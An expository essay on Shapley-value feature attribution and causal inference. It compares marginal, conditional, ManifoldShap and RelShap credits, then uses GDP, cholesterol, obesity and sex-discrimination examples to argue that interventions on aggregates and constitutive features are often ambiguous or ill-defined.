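In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose. The marginal version is true to the model because it credits only features that the model uses, while the conditional version is true to the data because it credits any feature that carries the relevant information. Their example is a linear model that predicts death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference,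 but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to be explained, the conditional version credited it and gave the other features less credit.

To argue for the marginal version, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and set the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This result was almost guaranteed, because setting one feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log-odds by the size of that feature's marginal Shapley value. The test also assumes that applicants can change any feature separately, but nobody can change their ratio of debt to income while keeping both their debt and their income the same.

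The experiment for the conditional version used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A lasso model may pick the wrong gene from a correlated group. The conditional version spread credit over the group and found more of the 40 genes than the marginal version did. The marginal version did about as well when an elastic net replaced the lasso, because the elastic net adds a ridge penalty that spreads the weights during training. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

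The two ways of spreading credit give different results for the country. A weak elastic-net penalty on the unscaled columns gives a *k* between 0 and 1/3, so GDP's marginal credit lies between −0.067 and 0, while its conditional credit is 0.023. The reason for spreading credit is also weaker here. A biologist can test the genes in a correlated group to find out which of them affects the drug response, but no such experiment is possible for GDP.

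Much of the disagreement is about whether giving credit to unused features is a fault. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine an auditor who has confirmed that a model ignores a sensitive feature, then sees the feature receive credit and wrongly concludes that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues see the same behaviour as a way to detect a model that uses other columns as stand-ins for the sensitive one. Both are right about their own case, but an auditor who sees only the credit can't tell which case applies.

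Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". The marginal version runs the model on impossible inputs. Their example is an engineered feature that equals the product of two others, which is an identity like the one for GDP. The conditional version requires modeling how the features are related, with a separate distribution for each of the 2^d subsets of the d features, and its results depend on which features the analyst lists. They recommend against using Shapley values as explanations except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

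### Estimating the match

The value of 3.62 was easy to calculate because the example specifies the exact distribution of the data. Analysts usually have to estimate such values from a table of data. The simplest approach is to average the model's predictions over the rows that match the revealed values, but this fails for finely measured quantities. If no other country has a GDP of exactly $100 billion, the only matching row is the country itself. Its population and GDP per capita are also unique, so whichever feature comes first gets the full 0.3, and each feature gets 0.1 on average. Sundararajan and Najmi derive this equal split for any case whose values are all unique. On the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise made the attributions of all ten features identical. They also tried averaging over rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the revealed values, but the two settings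 gave different attributions, and they found no clear way to choose between them.

Aas and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the data, such as a multivariate Gaussian. If the fitted distribution doesn't satisfy the identity, the prediction can depend on *k* again. Suppose population and GDP are known and the distribution fills in GDP per capita as 4.02 instead of 4. The prediction is then 4.02 − 0.02*k*, so a small error has a large effect if *k* is large.

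*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in the hidden features as the marginal version does, and then discards any input outside a region Z of realistic cases:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

In practice, a trained classifier can separate realistic inputs from unrealistic ones. The aim is to credit features for their effect on the model while ignoring its behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

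The definition requires a positive probability of landing in Z, which an exact identity rules out. If we set *g* to 11 and take *n* and *r* from a random country, the probability that they add up to exactly 11 is zero. An analyst would have to widen Z to accept inputs that miss the identity by up to a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the only countries left are those whose GDP is close to 11, and their average GDP per capita is 3.62. The other coalitions work the same way, so ManifoldShap's credits approach the conditional ones, including the credit for features that the model ignores. With a larger ε, the prediction for an accepted input can shift by up to ε times the size of *k*.

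### RelShap: taking the rules from the database

RelShap, which Lee and colleagues released in August 2026, enforces known rules instead of relying on an estimated distribution to satisfy them. Most of these rules are functional dependencies, in which the values in one or more columns determine the value in another. RelShap collects them from the database's declared keys, the query that built the table, and a search of the table itself. It also collects limits on the values a column can take and bans on certain combinations, such as two 1s in a one-hot code. Users then inspect the rules and choose which to enforce.

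During the Shapley calculation, RelShap allows only completions that obey the chosen rules. If two coalitions allow the same completions, it treats them as equivalent and runs the model once for both, which saves time without changing the Shapley values. The GDP identity gives three dependencies, since any two of the features fix the third. The eight coalitions therefore fall into five classes: the empty coalition, each feature alone, and one class for all coalitions of two or three features. These are the five rows of the table of expected predictions above.

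Whether RelShap saves time depends on the data. On TPC-H, a benchmark database where Lee and colleagues found 426 dependencies, it cut the time for a Kernel SHAP explanation from 6.5 seconds to 1.8. On a German credit dataset with six dependencies, it increased the time from 0.8 seconds to 1.6.

The main example is the rejected loan applicant aged 35. Kernel SHAP gave the applicant's life stage a credit of +0.2299, the largest of any feature. When RelShap enforced the rule that age determines life stage, the credit for life stage fell to exactly zero and age ranked first. An optional mode also traces each row back to its source records. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so revealing the age also reveals that person's employment status and total transactions. Adding a second 35-year-old applicant could change the explanation even if the first applicant and the model stayed the same.

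Lee and colleagues note that a derived feature's credit does not always fall to zero, and an example in their appendix shows why. Let x₁ be a whole number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and let x₂ be half of x₁, rounded up. For the model x₁ + x₂ at the point (7, 4), the prediction is 11 and the average is 7, which leaves a difference of 4 to divide between the two inputs. Lee and colleagues apply the first three methods in the table below to this example, and the last row applies the conditional definition.

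| How the hidden feature is filled in | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: ignore the revealed feature | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| One-way: x₁ fixes x₂, but x₂ says nothing about x₁ | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| Two-way: each value identifies the whole record | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional: x₂ = 4 means that x₁ is 7 or 8 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

The one-way method corresponds to RelShap when RelShap is given only the dependency. It moves half of the derived feature's credit to the feature that determines it. But when x₂ = 4 is the only revealed value, the method draws x₁ from the full range of 1 to 8, which produces impossible pairs such as (1, 4). This fallback conflicts with RelShap's formal definition, which excludes every completion that breaks a rule. The two-way and conditional methods both use only possible pairs, but one gives x₂ the same credit as x₁ and the other gives it more.

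If RelShap used the fallback, filling in the hidden features without regard to the identity whenever only one feature was known, the country's credits would be 0.05 + 0.25k for population, 0.05 − 0.1k for GDP and 0.2 − 0.15k for GDP per capita. Half of the marginal version's dependence on *k* would remain. Following the formal definition removes that dependence too, but it requires other countries with a GDP of exactly 11, and the table may not have any.

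Rules that hold only by accident would also affect the credits. If no two countries in the table have the same population, GDP or GDP per capita, each of these columns appears to determine all the others. The search would then discard the real rule, because it keeps only rules with no unnecessary columns. If nobody corrected the list of rules, each feature would appear to determine all the others and would get a credit of 0.1.

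### How good is the evidence for RelShap?

Lee and colleagues tested RelShap on a model whose behaviour they had designed. The model takes a person's age and life stage and returns 1 if the person is over 50 and 0 otherwise. If the two inputs contradict each other, it also adds δ times an amount that depends on the life stage. The data contain no such contradictions, so the researchers reasoned that age should always get more credit than life stage. They raised δ from 0 to 10 and counted how often each method gave age more credit.

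RelShap always ranked age first. Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first more often as δ rose. ManifoldShap and Conditional SHAP, which estimates the conditional version, were less sensitive to δ but still ranked life stage first for a substantial share of people. The table shows how many of each method's coalitions broke the rule linking age to life stage.

| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule |
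|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

The test shows that estimated distributions can include impossible inputs, and that a few of them can distort an explanation. But its design favours RelShap in the comparison of explanations. The model behaves abnormally only on impossible inputs, so δ doesn't affect any method that avoids them. Someone who wants an explanation of the program could also reject the test's standard of success, since the program does use life stage when δ is above 0.

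Avoiding impossible inputs does not guarantee that age ranks first. Suppose everyone in the "older" life stage is over 50, as in Lee and colleagues' sample rows. For a 63-year-old, knowing either feature is enough to show that the prediction is 1. An exact conditional calculation would therefore give the two features equal credit, even though it uses no impossible inputs. Small estimation errors would break such ties in either direction, which could explain some of the cases where Conditional SHAP ranked life stage first. Ranking age above life stage requires the further assumption that a feature deserves more credit than the features it determines.

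They repeated the test with four features and again on two real datasets, this time measuring how much each explanation changed as δ rose. When RelShap enforced all the relevant rules, its explanations did not change. But a method that always divided the credit equally would have passed too, so stability under this test is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

The wider experiments covered nine datasets, four kinds of model and three ways of sampling coalitions. On average across the datasets, standard methods produced impossible inputs, which broke at least one dependency, in 64–74% of coalitions. The rate for Kernel SHAP ranged from about 6% on a small university database to 99% on TPC-H.

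The effect on the explanations varied more. Lee and colleagues measured how much the three top-ranked features changed when the rules were enforced, and compared the difference with a benchmark based on randomly reshuffled rankings. With dependencies alone, the average change was well above the benchmark for speed-dating data and TPC-H. It was below the benchmark on four of the nine datasets, including one on employees' access requests, where 56% of Kernel SHAP's coalitions broke a rule. Averaged over all the settings, the changes to Kernel SHAP's rankings were also below the benchmark. A model may give similar outputs on possible and impossible inputs, so removing the impossible ones may make little difference.

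The real datasets have no known correct attributions, so a large change on them shows only that the two methods disagree, though Lee and colleagues describe these changes as corrections. The experiments also did not test whether people found the new explanations more useful.

### Several valid completions

Even a perfect list of rules would not determine the country's credits. If we know only that GDP is 11, the identity requires only that population and GDP per capita add up to 11. One method might keep population at its average of 7.5, which makes GDP per capita 3.5. Another might keep GDP per capita at its average of 3.7, which makes population 7.3. The conditional version averages over all countries with this GDP and gets a GDP per capita of 3.62. None of these methods uses an impossible input. The table shows the resulting credits, with the values of all other coalitions unchanged.

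| Completion when only GDP is known | Prediction | Population | GDP | GDP per capita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep population at its average | 3.5 | 0.083 | −0.017 | 0.233 |
| Average over countries with this GDP | 3.62 | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.213 |
| Keep GDP per capita at its average | 3.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

GDP counts against the prediction in the first row and in its favour in the other two. Neither the identity nor the data determines which is right. The identity doesn't make any of the three features the source of the others, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that ordinary conditional Shapley values are the same whether one feature causes another, the two influence each other, or they share a cause.

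## Why is changing GDP alone not a well-defined intervention?

Suppose a finance minister asks what the model would predict for the example country if its GDP doubled to $200 billion. This intervention is do(*g* = 11.3), where *g* is now 11. Shapley values can't answer the question, because the marginal version runs the model on combinations of inputs no country could have, and the conditional version compares the country with other countries. The question is also incomplete, and each way of completing it has a different problem.

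An analyst might ask what a model predicts if GDP doubles while population and GDP per capita stay the same. This is contradictory because GDP is population times GDP per capita, so ten million people with $10,000 each can only have a GDP of $100 billion. If she doesn't specify what happens to population and GDP per capita, her question is ambiguous, because GDP could double in several ways that lead to different predictions.

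| How GDP reaches $200 billion | Population | GDP per capita | Prediction | Change in prediction per unit of *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per capita doubles | 10 million | $20,000 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Population doubles | 20 million | $10,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Both rise by about 41% | 14.1 million | $14,100 | 4.15 | 0.5 |
| Population falls by about a fifth | 7.9 million | $25,100 | 4.4 | 1.33 |

Estimating GDP's total effect would require the ambiguous intervention, and estimating its direct effect would require the contradictory one. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, defines the total effect of X on Y as the difference in Y when ideal interventions set X to different values, and the direct effect as the difference when further interventions also hold every other variable in the model fixed. Dong notes that these definitions assume that the variables in a causal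 model have only causal relationships with one another, which rules out logical ones.

### Moving along the identity

In three dimensions, the identity g = n + r describes a flat surface, and a real change can only move a country from one point on this surface to another. Let f_n, f_g and f_r be a model's gradients for the three inputs. A small change in a real country satisfies dg = dn + dr, and it changes the output by

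df = f_n dn + f_g dg + f_r dr.

If population stays fixed, then dn = 0 and dr = dg, so the output changes by f_g + f_r per unit change in *g*. If GDP per capita stays fixed, then dr = 0 and dn = dg, so the output changes by f_g + f_n per unit. For fₖ, where f_g = k, f_n = −k and f_r = 1 − k, these rates are k + (1 − k) = 1 and k − k = 0.

The minister has left out a fact about the country, and she can't resolve the ambiguity by learning more about the program, because neither rate depends on *k*.

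More generally, suppose a share *s* of the rise in *g* comes from GDP per capita and the rest from population. The rate is then f_g + s f_r + (1 − s) f_n, which equals *s* for every fₖ. The share can be any number, including one above 1 if population falls as GDP rises, or below 0 if population grows faster than GDP, so that GDP per capita falls.

The two rates agree only if f_r = f_n. If this holds for all real countries, a small rise in *n* has the same effect on the prediction as an equal rise in *r*, so the prediction depends on *n* and *r* only through their sum *g*, the logarithm of GDP. For example, if a model estimates the logarithm of a country's energy use as 0.9*g*, doubling GDP adds 0.27 to the estimate whether the increase comes from population, GDP per capita or both. A model that predicts GDP per capita can't meet this condition.

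Comparing countries gives another candidate for the effect of GDP, but it doesn't show what happens when one country's GDP changes. Among the countries in the example, expected GDP per capita rises by 0.4 for each unit of *g*, so it is 3.62 at g = 11 and 3.74 at g = 11.3. The example country already has a GDP per capita of 4, so the minister would be wrong to expect 3.74 after doubling GDP. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, point out that if setting a variable meant selecting cases that already have the desired value, an experimenter would only have to wait for such cases to appear. They say this definition mistakes a sampling technique for an intervention.

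Shortening the list of variables can hide the ambiguity, but doesn't remove it. *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (Spirtes) defines a manipulation of some variables as an action that sets them and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. Whether an action manipulates GDP alone therefore depends on what else is on the list. If the list contains GDP and population, changing GDP alone also changes GDP per capita, and the effect is 1. If it contains GDP and GDP per capita, changing GDP alone also changes population, and the effect is 0. Both lists describe the same countries completely. If the list contains all three variables, no action can change GDP without changing at least one of the others.

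### Independent fixability

The philosopher James Woodward has given the best-known account of what counts as an intervention. As Dong summarises it, an intervention on X must override X's usual causes, affect the outcome Y only through X, and be statistically independent of anything that affects Y by another route. The model with k = 0.5 uses all three inputs. Anything that raises a country's GDP also changes its population or its GDP per capita, and so affects the prediction through an input other than GDP. On a strict reading, then, nothing could count as an intervention on GDP.

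*Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) discusses a condition called independent fixability, which such sets of variables violate. The condition requires that it be possible to set each variable to any of its values, whatever values other interventions give the rest. "Possible" here means consistent with definitions, logic and mathematics, so an intervention can qualify even if it is too expensive to carry out. Any two of *n*, *g* and *r* meet the condition, but all three together do not. The condition therefore shows that the full list is unsuitable for ordinary causal analysis, but not which variable to remove.

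In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) give an example without a ratio. The hours a person spends in a day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24. A causal graph that shows the person's decisions as a common cause of all four wrongly suggests that someone could set them separately. Nobody can spend seven hours on each, for example, because that would take 28. A researcher also can't separate the effect on health of an extra hour of work from the effect of losing the hour of sleep or exercise it replaces. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider using the person's intention to decide which variable the intervention was on, but object that people often don't understand their own motives.

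Woodward doesn't think every such relationship rules out causal claims. A property supervenes on others if it can't differ unless they do, as the temperature of a gas supervenes on the motions of its molecules. Some philosophers have argued that a mental state has no effects of its own, because its apparent effects disappear if we hold the underlying brain state fixed. Woodward replies that we shouldn't hold the brain state fixed, because the mental state then couldn't change. In the graphical version that Dong describes, the rules allow an intervention to act on the outcome through the underlying state as well.

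This exemption removes the contradiction for GDP. If GDP supervenes on population and GDP per capita, an intervention on GDP is allowed to change either or both of them. But every row of the table above then describes a legitimate intervention on GDP, and the predictions still differ between rows.

The exemption also requires deciding which variables are the underlying ones. This is clear for temperature, because the molecular motions fix the temperature but the temperature doesn't fix the motions. For GDP, supervenience can't settle the choice, because GDP, population and GDP per capita each supervene on the other two. If GDP and population are the underlying pair, changing GDP while holding population fixed changes GDP per capita, and the effect is 1. If GDP and GDP per capita are the underlying pair, changing GDP while holding GDP per capita fixed changes population, and the effect is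 0.

Aggregates, at least, must therefore meet an additional requirement. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) argues that some sets of variables are better than others for causal analysis. Dong lists him among those who accept a variable as a cause of an outcome only if interventions on it are well defined with respect to that outcome.

### Total cholesterol

The standard example of an ambiguous intervention comes from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004). The paper describes hypothetical researchers who conclude from observational data that high cholesterol causes heart disease and therefore recommend low-cholesterol diets. They don't know that total cholesterol has two components, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets change the two in different proportions, so trials of different diets give different results.

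The table shows the probabilities in the example. The population shares follow from its assumptions that 20% of people have high HDL, 40% have high LDL, and the two are independent.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

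The overall risk is 0.48. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could reduce it to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on which component is high. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, the risk is 0.61 because most of them have high LDL. This average doesn't predict the risk under either way of setting cholesterol to medium.

A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. Random assignment removes confounding by making the groups alike at the start, but a trial of one drug measures only the effect of changing cholesterol the way that drug does. Spirtes and Scheines regard a single number from such a trial as misleading without a warning that another way of changing cholesterol could give a different one. They suggest reporting the full range of possible effects, averaging over the ways of making the change with explicit prior probabilities, or answering "can't tell".

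They also changed the risk of heart disease to 0.1 for low total cholesterol, 0.3 for medium and 0.8 for high, whatever the components. Setting total cholesterol to medium then has a single effect on heart disease, as when f_r = f_n for GDP. But HDL also affects another illness, and setting total cholesterol to medium still leaves the risk of that illness at either 0.2 or 0.9, depending on whether HDL is low or high. An intervention can therefore be well defined for one outcome and ambiguous for another. Similarly, changing GDP alone is well defined for a model that estimates energy use only from GDP, but ambiguous for a model that predicts GDP per capita.

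The possibility of ambiguous interventions also limits what anyone can learn from observational data. Spirtes and Scheines considered a dataset that records total cholesterol, heart disease and two other illnesses, but not HDL or LDL. In the original example, a researcher who assumes that all interventions are unambiguous can't determine six of the 12 possible effects of one variable on another. Without this assumption, the researcher can't determine ten of them.

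Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, present the cholesterol case as history. By their account, researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol, and some experiments found that higher cholesterol reduced heart disease while others found the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines call their version hypothetical and use invented numbers. The hypothetical version is enough to make the logical point, but the historical one, if accurate, would show that the problem can mislead researchers in practice.

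Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) give a continuous version in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*. LDL and HDL are independent with equal variances, and a score for heart disease averages 2 × LDL − HDL. A model fitted only to total cholesterol predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the score by ½. But raising LDL by 1 raises the score by 2, and raising HDL by 1 lowers the score by 1. The country data show the same pattern. Comparing countries gives 0.4, while changing GDP per capita gives 1 and changing population gives 0.

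A defender of the fitted model could say that an experimenter who raised LDL wasn't intervening on total cholesterol. Similarly, someone who believes that the effect of GDP is 1 could dismiss a case where immigration doubled GDP by saying that it was an intervention on population. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that such replies can become circular. If an action counts as a given intervention exactly when its results match the model's prediction for that intervention, then every model that fits the observational data passes every test. A causal claim is testable only if the person making it specifies which actions count, independently of their results.

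The researchers in the cholesterol example could resolve the ambiguity by discovering LDL and HDL, but an analyst with the country data has nothing similar to discover, because population and GDP per capita are already in the table.

### Obesity and the consistency assumption

Epidemiologists have long argued about a similar problem. Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman argued in 2008 that studies of obesity and mortality fail to meet the consistency condition. For body mass index, this condition holds if a person with an index of 25 would have had the same outcome if an intervention had set it to 25. They thought it fails because the studies do not specify how anyone's index would change, and different methods might lead to different mortality even if they gave the same person the same index.

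Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects this argument. He says that do(obesity = x) describes an ideal intervention that makes the minimal change needed to set obesity to *x* and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to obesity. Diet and exercise have side effects, so their effects may differ from the effect of obesity itself, but he argues that this doesn't make the effect of obesity undefined. In his framework, consistency follows from the definition of a counterfactual, so a badly designed study can't violate it.

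Pearl draws a comparison with smoking. No available policy can stop people from smoking, but governments can restrict cigarette advertising. Researchers who study such restrictions may still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, because this effect is a stable biological fact that helps them predict the results of many policies. For example, if smoking had no effect on cancer, they could conclude that cigarette taxes wouldn't reduce cancer either. Pearl also points out that doctors measure blood pressure and discuss its effects without specifying how they would change it.

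Pearl's reply is convincing when the difficulty is that nobody has a clean way to make the change. A method of losing weight may also affect the heart in ways unrelated to weight, and it makes sense to ask what the weight loss would have done without that side effect. But the reply doesn't help with the contradictory intervention on GDP. Pearl imagines Nature carrying out the ideal intervention with abilities no human has. Nature could presumably change a country's GDP overnight, but it could not make 10 million people with $10,000 each have a total of $200 billion.

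The reply does not remove the ambiguity either. We can set GDP to $200 billion by changing only GDP per capita or only population. Each option leaves the other variable as it was, so there is no single minimal change. When discussing the effect of a town's temperature, Pearl recommends freezing the influences on it, such as wind speed, at their current values. Doing the same for GDP would mean freezing both population and GDP per capita, which would bring back the contradiction.

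Pearl accepts that some instructions have no single effect. He gives the example "paint the wall red or blue", and says that such partly specified actions produce a range of values unless someone adds assumptions. "Double GDP" is also partly specified, because it can be done by changing population, GDP per capita or both.

One of Pearl's examples seems closer to an identity. Under the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, the pressure in a tyre can't change unless the volume, temperature or amount of gas also changes. He says we can still discuss the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is. This works to the extent that the ride depends on the temperature and amount of gas only through the pressure, which is the analogue of f_r = f_n. For damage to the rubber, it would matter whether the pressure rose because someone pumped in air or because the tyre got hot. The gas law also differs from an identity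 because pressure has a separate physical meaning, as the force of the gas on the wall of the tyre.

The identity linking GDP, population and GDP per capita doesn't determine which quantities are basic, so it doesn't settle what else changes when GDP does. One could similarly argue that the minimal intervention changes GDP, holds population fixed and lets GDP per capita follow, because statisticians usually derive GDP per capita from the other two. This gives a definite effect of 1, but an economist who thinks of output as workers times productivity could reasonably choose differently.

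Body mass index has both kinds of difficulty. Since adults' heights change little, changing the index in practice means changing weight. But two people who reach the same weight may have different amounts of fat. This difference is part of what the index measures, so it is not a side effect of how they changed their weight. Pearl accepts that the index is a coarse proxy and says that obesity should ideally be described by a list of factors. For the country, the corresponding step is to specify two of the three variables. The intervention do(n = 7, g = 11.3) is neither contradictory nor ambiguous, because the identity fixes GDP per capita at $20,000.

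### When changing an aggregate has one effect

Total cholesterol is an aggregate, a quantity that combines several components, usually by adding or averaging them. Tsao and colleagues name GDP as another. They write an aggregate as the identity A = Σ αⱼAⱼ. If the outcome changes by βⱼ for each unit of component *j*, the effect of raising A by one unit is

Σ βⱼdⱼ, where Σ αⱼdⱼ = 1.

Here dⱼ is the average amount by which the intervention changes component *j*. They argue that any causal claim about an aggregate assumes some distribution of changes among the components, even if the researcher never states it. In the country example, *n* and *r* each have a weight of 1, and their effects on the prediction are 0 and 1 respectively, so the formula gives an effect equal to the change in *r*, which is the share *s* from earlier.

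The effect is the same for every intervention only if each βⱼ is the same multiple of its αⱼ. For the country, this again means f_r = f_n. Tsao and colleagues consider this condition very strong. For education and wages, it would mean that an extra year in kindergarten raises later earnings as much as an extra year in high school.

Economists use instrumental variables to estimate causal effects without an experiment. An instrument is a variable that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome in no other way. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues used national savings rates as an instrument to estimate the effect of GDP on democracy. When the cause is an aggregate, the estimate depends on how strongly the instrument changes each component. An instrument that changed GDP only through population would give an effect of 0 on the model's prediction, while one that changed it only through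 GDP per capita would give an effect of 1.

In one simulation, two components have effects of 1 and 2, and the instrument moves both equally. The estimate approaches 1.5 as the sample grows. But the effect of raising the aggregate by one unit ranges from 0, if the intervention changes the first component by 2, to 4, if it changes that component by −2. More data makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still doesn't apply to a policy that moves the components in other proportions.

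In November 2026, Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proved a general condition for setting an average to have one effect. Consider an area containing several places. In place *i*, which has weight wᵢ, the outcome changes by βᵢ for each unit of the input. Changing the area's average input has one effect, *b*, on the average outcome if and only if

Σ wᵢβᵢsᵢ = b Σ wᵢsᵢ

for every permitted set of changes sᵢ. If every combination of changes is permitted, all the βᵢ must be equal. If the only permitted change is the same shift everywhere, the condition always holds, and *b* is the weighted average of the βᵢ.

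Huang's example has two places of equal weight, where the input's effects on the outcome are 2 and 0. If the average input falls by 1, the average outcome falls by 1 when both places change equally, by 2 when only the responsive place changes, and not at all when only the other one does.

The same algebra applies to GDP, with population and GDP per capita replacing the two places. GDP has an effect of 1 if every permitted change leaves population fixed, an effect of 0 if every permitted change leaves GDP per capita fixed, and no single effect if both kinds of change are permitted. An explanation can therefore make "the effect of GDP" well defined by stating a restriction on how GDP changes, but the number applies only under that restriction.

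Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, avoid the ambiguity by defining the aggregate variable by its effects. Their method groups detailed states that have the same effect on the outcome and treats each group as one value of a new variable, so setting the variable to a given value has only one effect. Applied to the country model, the method would group countries with the same GDP per capita, since the model gives them the same prediction. The resulting cause would be GDP per capita rather than GDP.

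For some aggregates, even the direction of causation is ambiguous. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe four variables in which X₁ determines Y₁ and Y₂ determines X₂. Let X̄ be the average of X₁ and X₂, and Ȳ the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ finds that changing X̄ changes Ȳ, but not the reverse. Someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ finds that changing Ȳ changes X̄. They conclude that the direction depends on both the system and the available actions.

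Dominik Janzing co-wrote both the defence of the marginal Shapley value and *Phenomenological Causality*. In the defence, an intervention changes a number in a program. *Phenomenological Causality* asks which policies that influence gross national product (a close relative of GDP) should count as interventions on it. It proposes starting with a set of elementary actions and saying that X causes Y if each action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or changes the relation and leaves X alone.

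Under this definition, the direction of the arrow between GDP and GDP per capita depends on which actions are elementary. Suppose the elementary actions are raising productivity with population fixed, and admitting migrants who are as productive as existing residents. Higher productivity changes both GDP per capita and GDP, while migration changes only GDP, so GDP per capita causes GDP. If the migrants instead produce nothing, their arrival lowers GDP per capita and leaves GDP unchanged, so GDP causes GDP per capita.

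## Does the problem extend to features that make up a social category?

Philosophers call any relation that makes something the kind of thing it is "constitutive", whether or not it is arithmetic. A university's departments and students, for example, are part of what makes it a university, not causes of its being one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) use this example in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* to distinguish constitution from causation. A cause comes before its effect, as when a thrown rock breaks a window a moment later, while a constitutive relation holds at a single time. They argue that many supposed effects of a person's sex or race are part of what makes up the category. If so, changing sex alone could be as problematic as changing GDP alone, even though no equation links sex to the other features.

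### Sex and department choice at Berkeley

Their main case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men, and sometimes slightly better. The overall gap arose because more women applied to departments with many applicants for each place. Pearl draws this as a causal graph in which sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. Writing S for sex, D for department and A for admission, the equations are

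D = f(S) and A = g(S, D).

The direct effect of being female rather than male in the maths department is then g(female, maths) − g(male, maths). The intervention would require everyone to apply to maths, and the effect is the difference between the results when they all write "female" on the form and when they all write "male". Pearl interprets the direct effect as intentional discrimination.

This calculation relies on modularity, the assumption that each equation describes a separate mechanism, so that an intervention on one leaves the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails for sex. They use religion as an example because few people think of being Catholic as a physical trait. Suppose a researcher draws arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and belief in papal infallibility. Under modularity, the researcher could replace Sunday Mass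 with Saturday services at a synagogue for all Catholics, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. Reversing the arrows, so that the beliefs and practices cause the status, doesn't help, because it is still unclear what Catholicism would be without them.

Individual Catholics can differ from the pattern. Clara, in their example, is a Catholic who rejects Pope Francis and hasn't attended Mass since she was six. A researcher could describe such a candidate to an employer and record the response. But the Pope's role would still be part of what Catholicism is in her society, whatever Clara believes.

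They make the same argument about maths, which they call "a male-y thing". More men than women apply to maths departments, people encourage men more than women to see maths as a suitable career, and decision-makers associate it with men. On their account, these facts are part of what being male or female means in that society. Equalising the choices of men and women would change this meaning, and perhaps how admissions staff respond to the word "female" on a form. The direct effect in the altered world might therefore be poor evidence of discrimination in the actual one.

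To show that sex must be more than a physical trait, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't like sex discrimination, because society doesn't otherwise treat people differently according to their earlobes. If people with attached earlobes also faced pressure to avoid maths, rejecting them would be wrong in a further way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the social patterns in the "indirect" effects are what make the direct effect discriminatory. Kohler-Hausmann had already argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that a theory of discrimination needs an account of what constitutes the category, as well as a moral theory of fair treatment.

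The earlobe example explains why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong, but it doesn't show that the direct effect is undefined. Dropping a lit match is much worse in a dry forest than on wet sand, even though the dryness isn't part of the match. Their conclusion also depends on which features are constitutive. They say only that papal infallibility isn't modular if it is constitutive of Catholicism, and they don't offer a test for whether it is.

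### Changing the signal instead

*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, applies the objection to a test for employment discrimination in Pearl's textbook. The test asks whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. According to the post, the test mistakenly treats race as skin type or physical appearance alone.

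Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that researchers can test for racial discrimination without changing anyone's race. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under stereotypically Black or white names, and the names affected how often employers called back. The experiment was informative because employers treat a name as a signal of race. Weinberger describes it using a category C, a signal S that reliably tracks C, and an outcome Y. The researcher changes S to the value it would have had if C had been different, then records the change in Y. Choosing the signal requires outside knowledge. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records and a survey to pick names, and they excluded some disproportionately African-American names, such as Jerome, because respondents did not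 recognise them as such.

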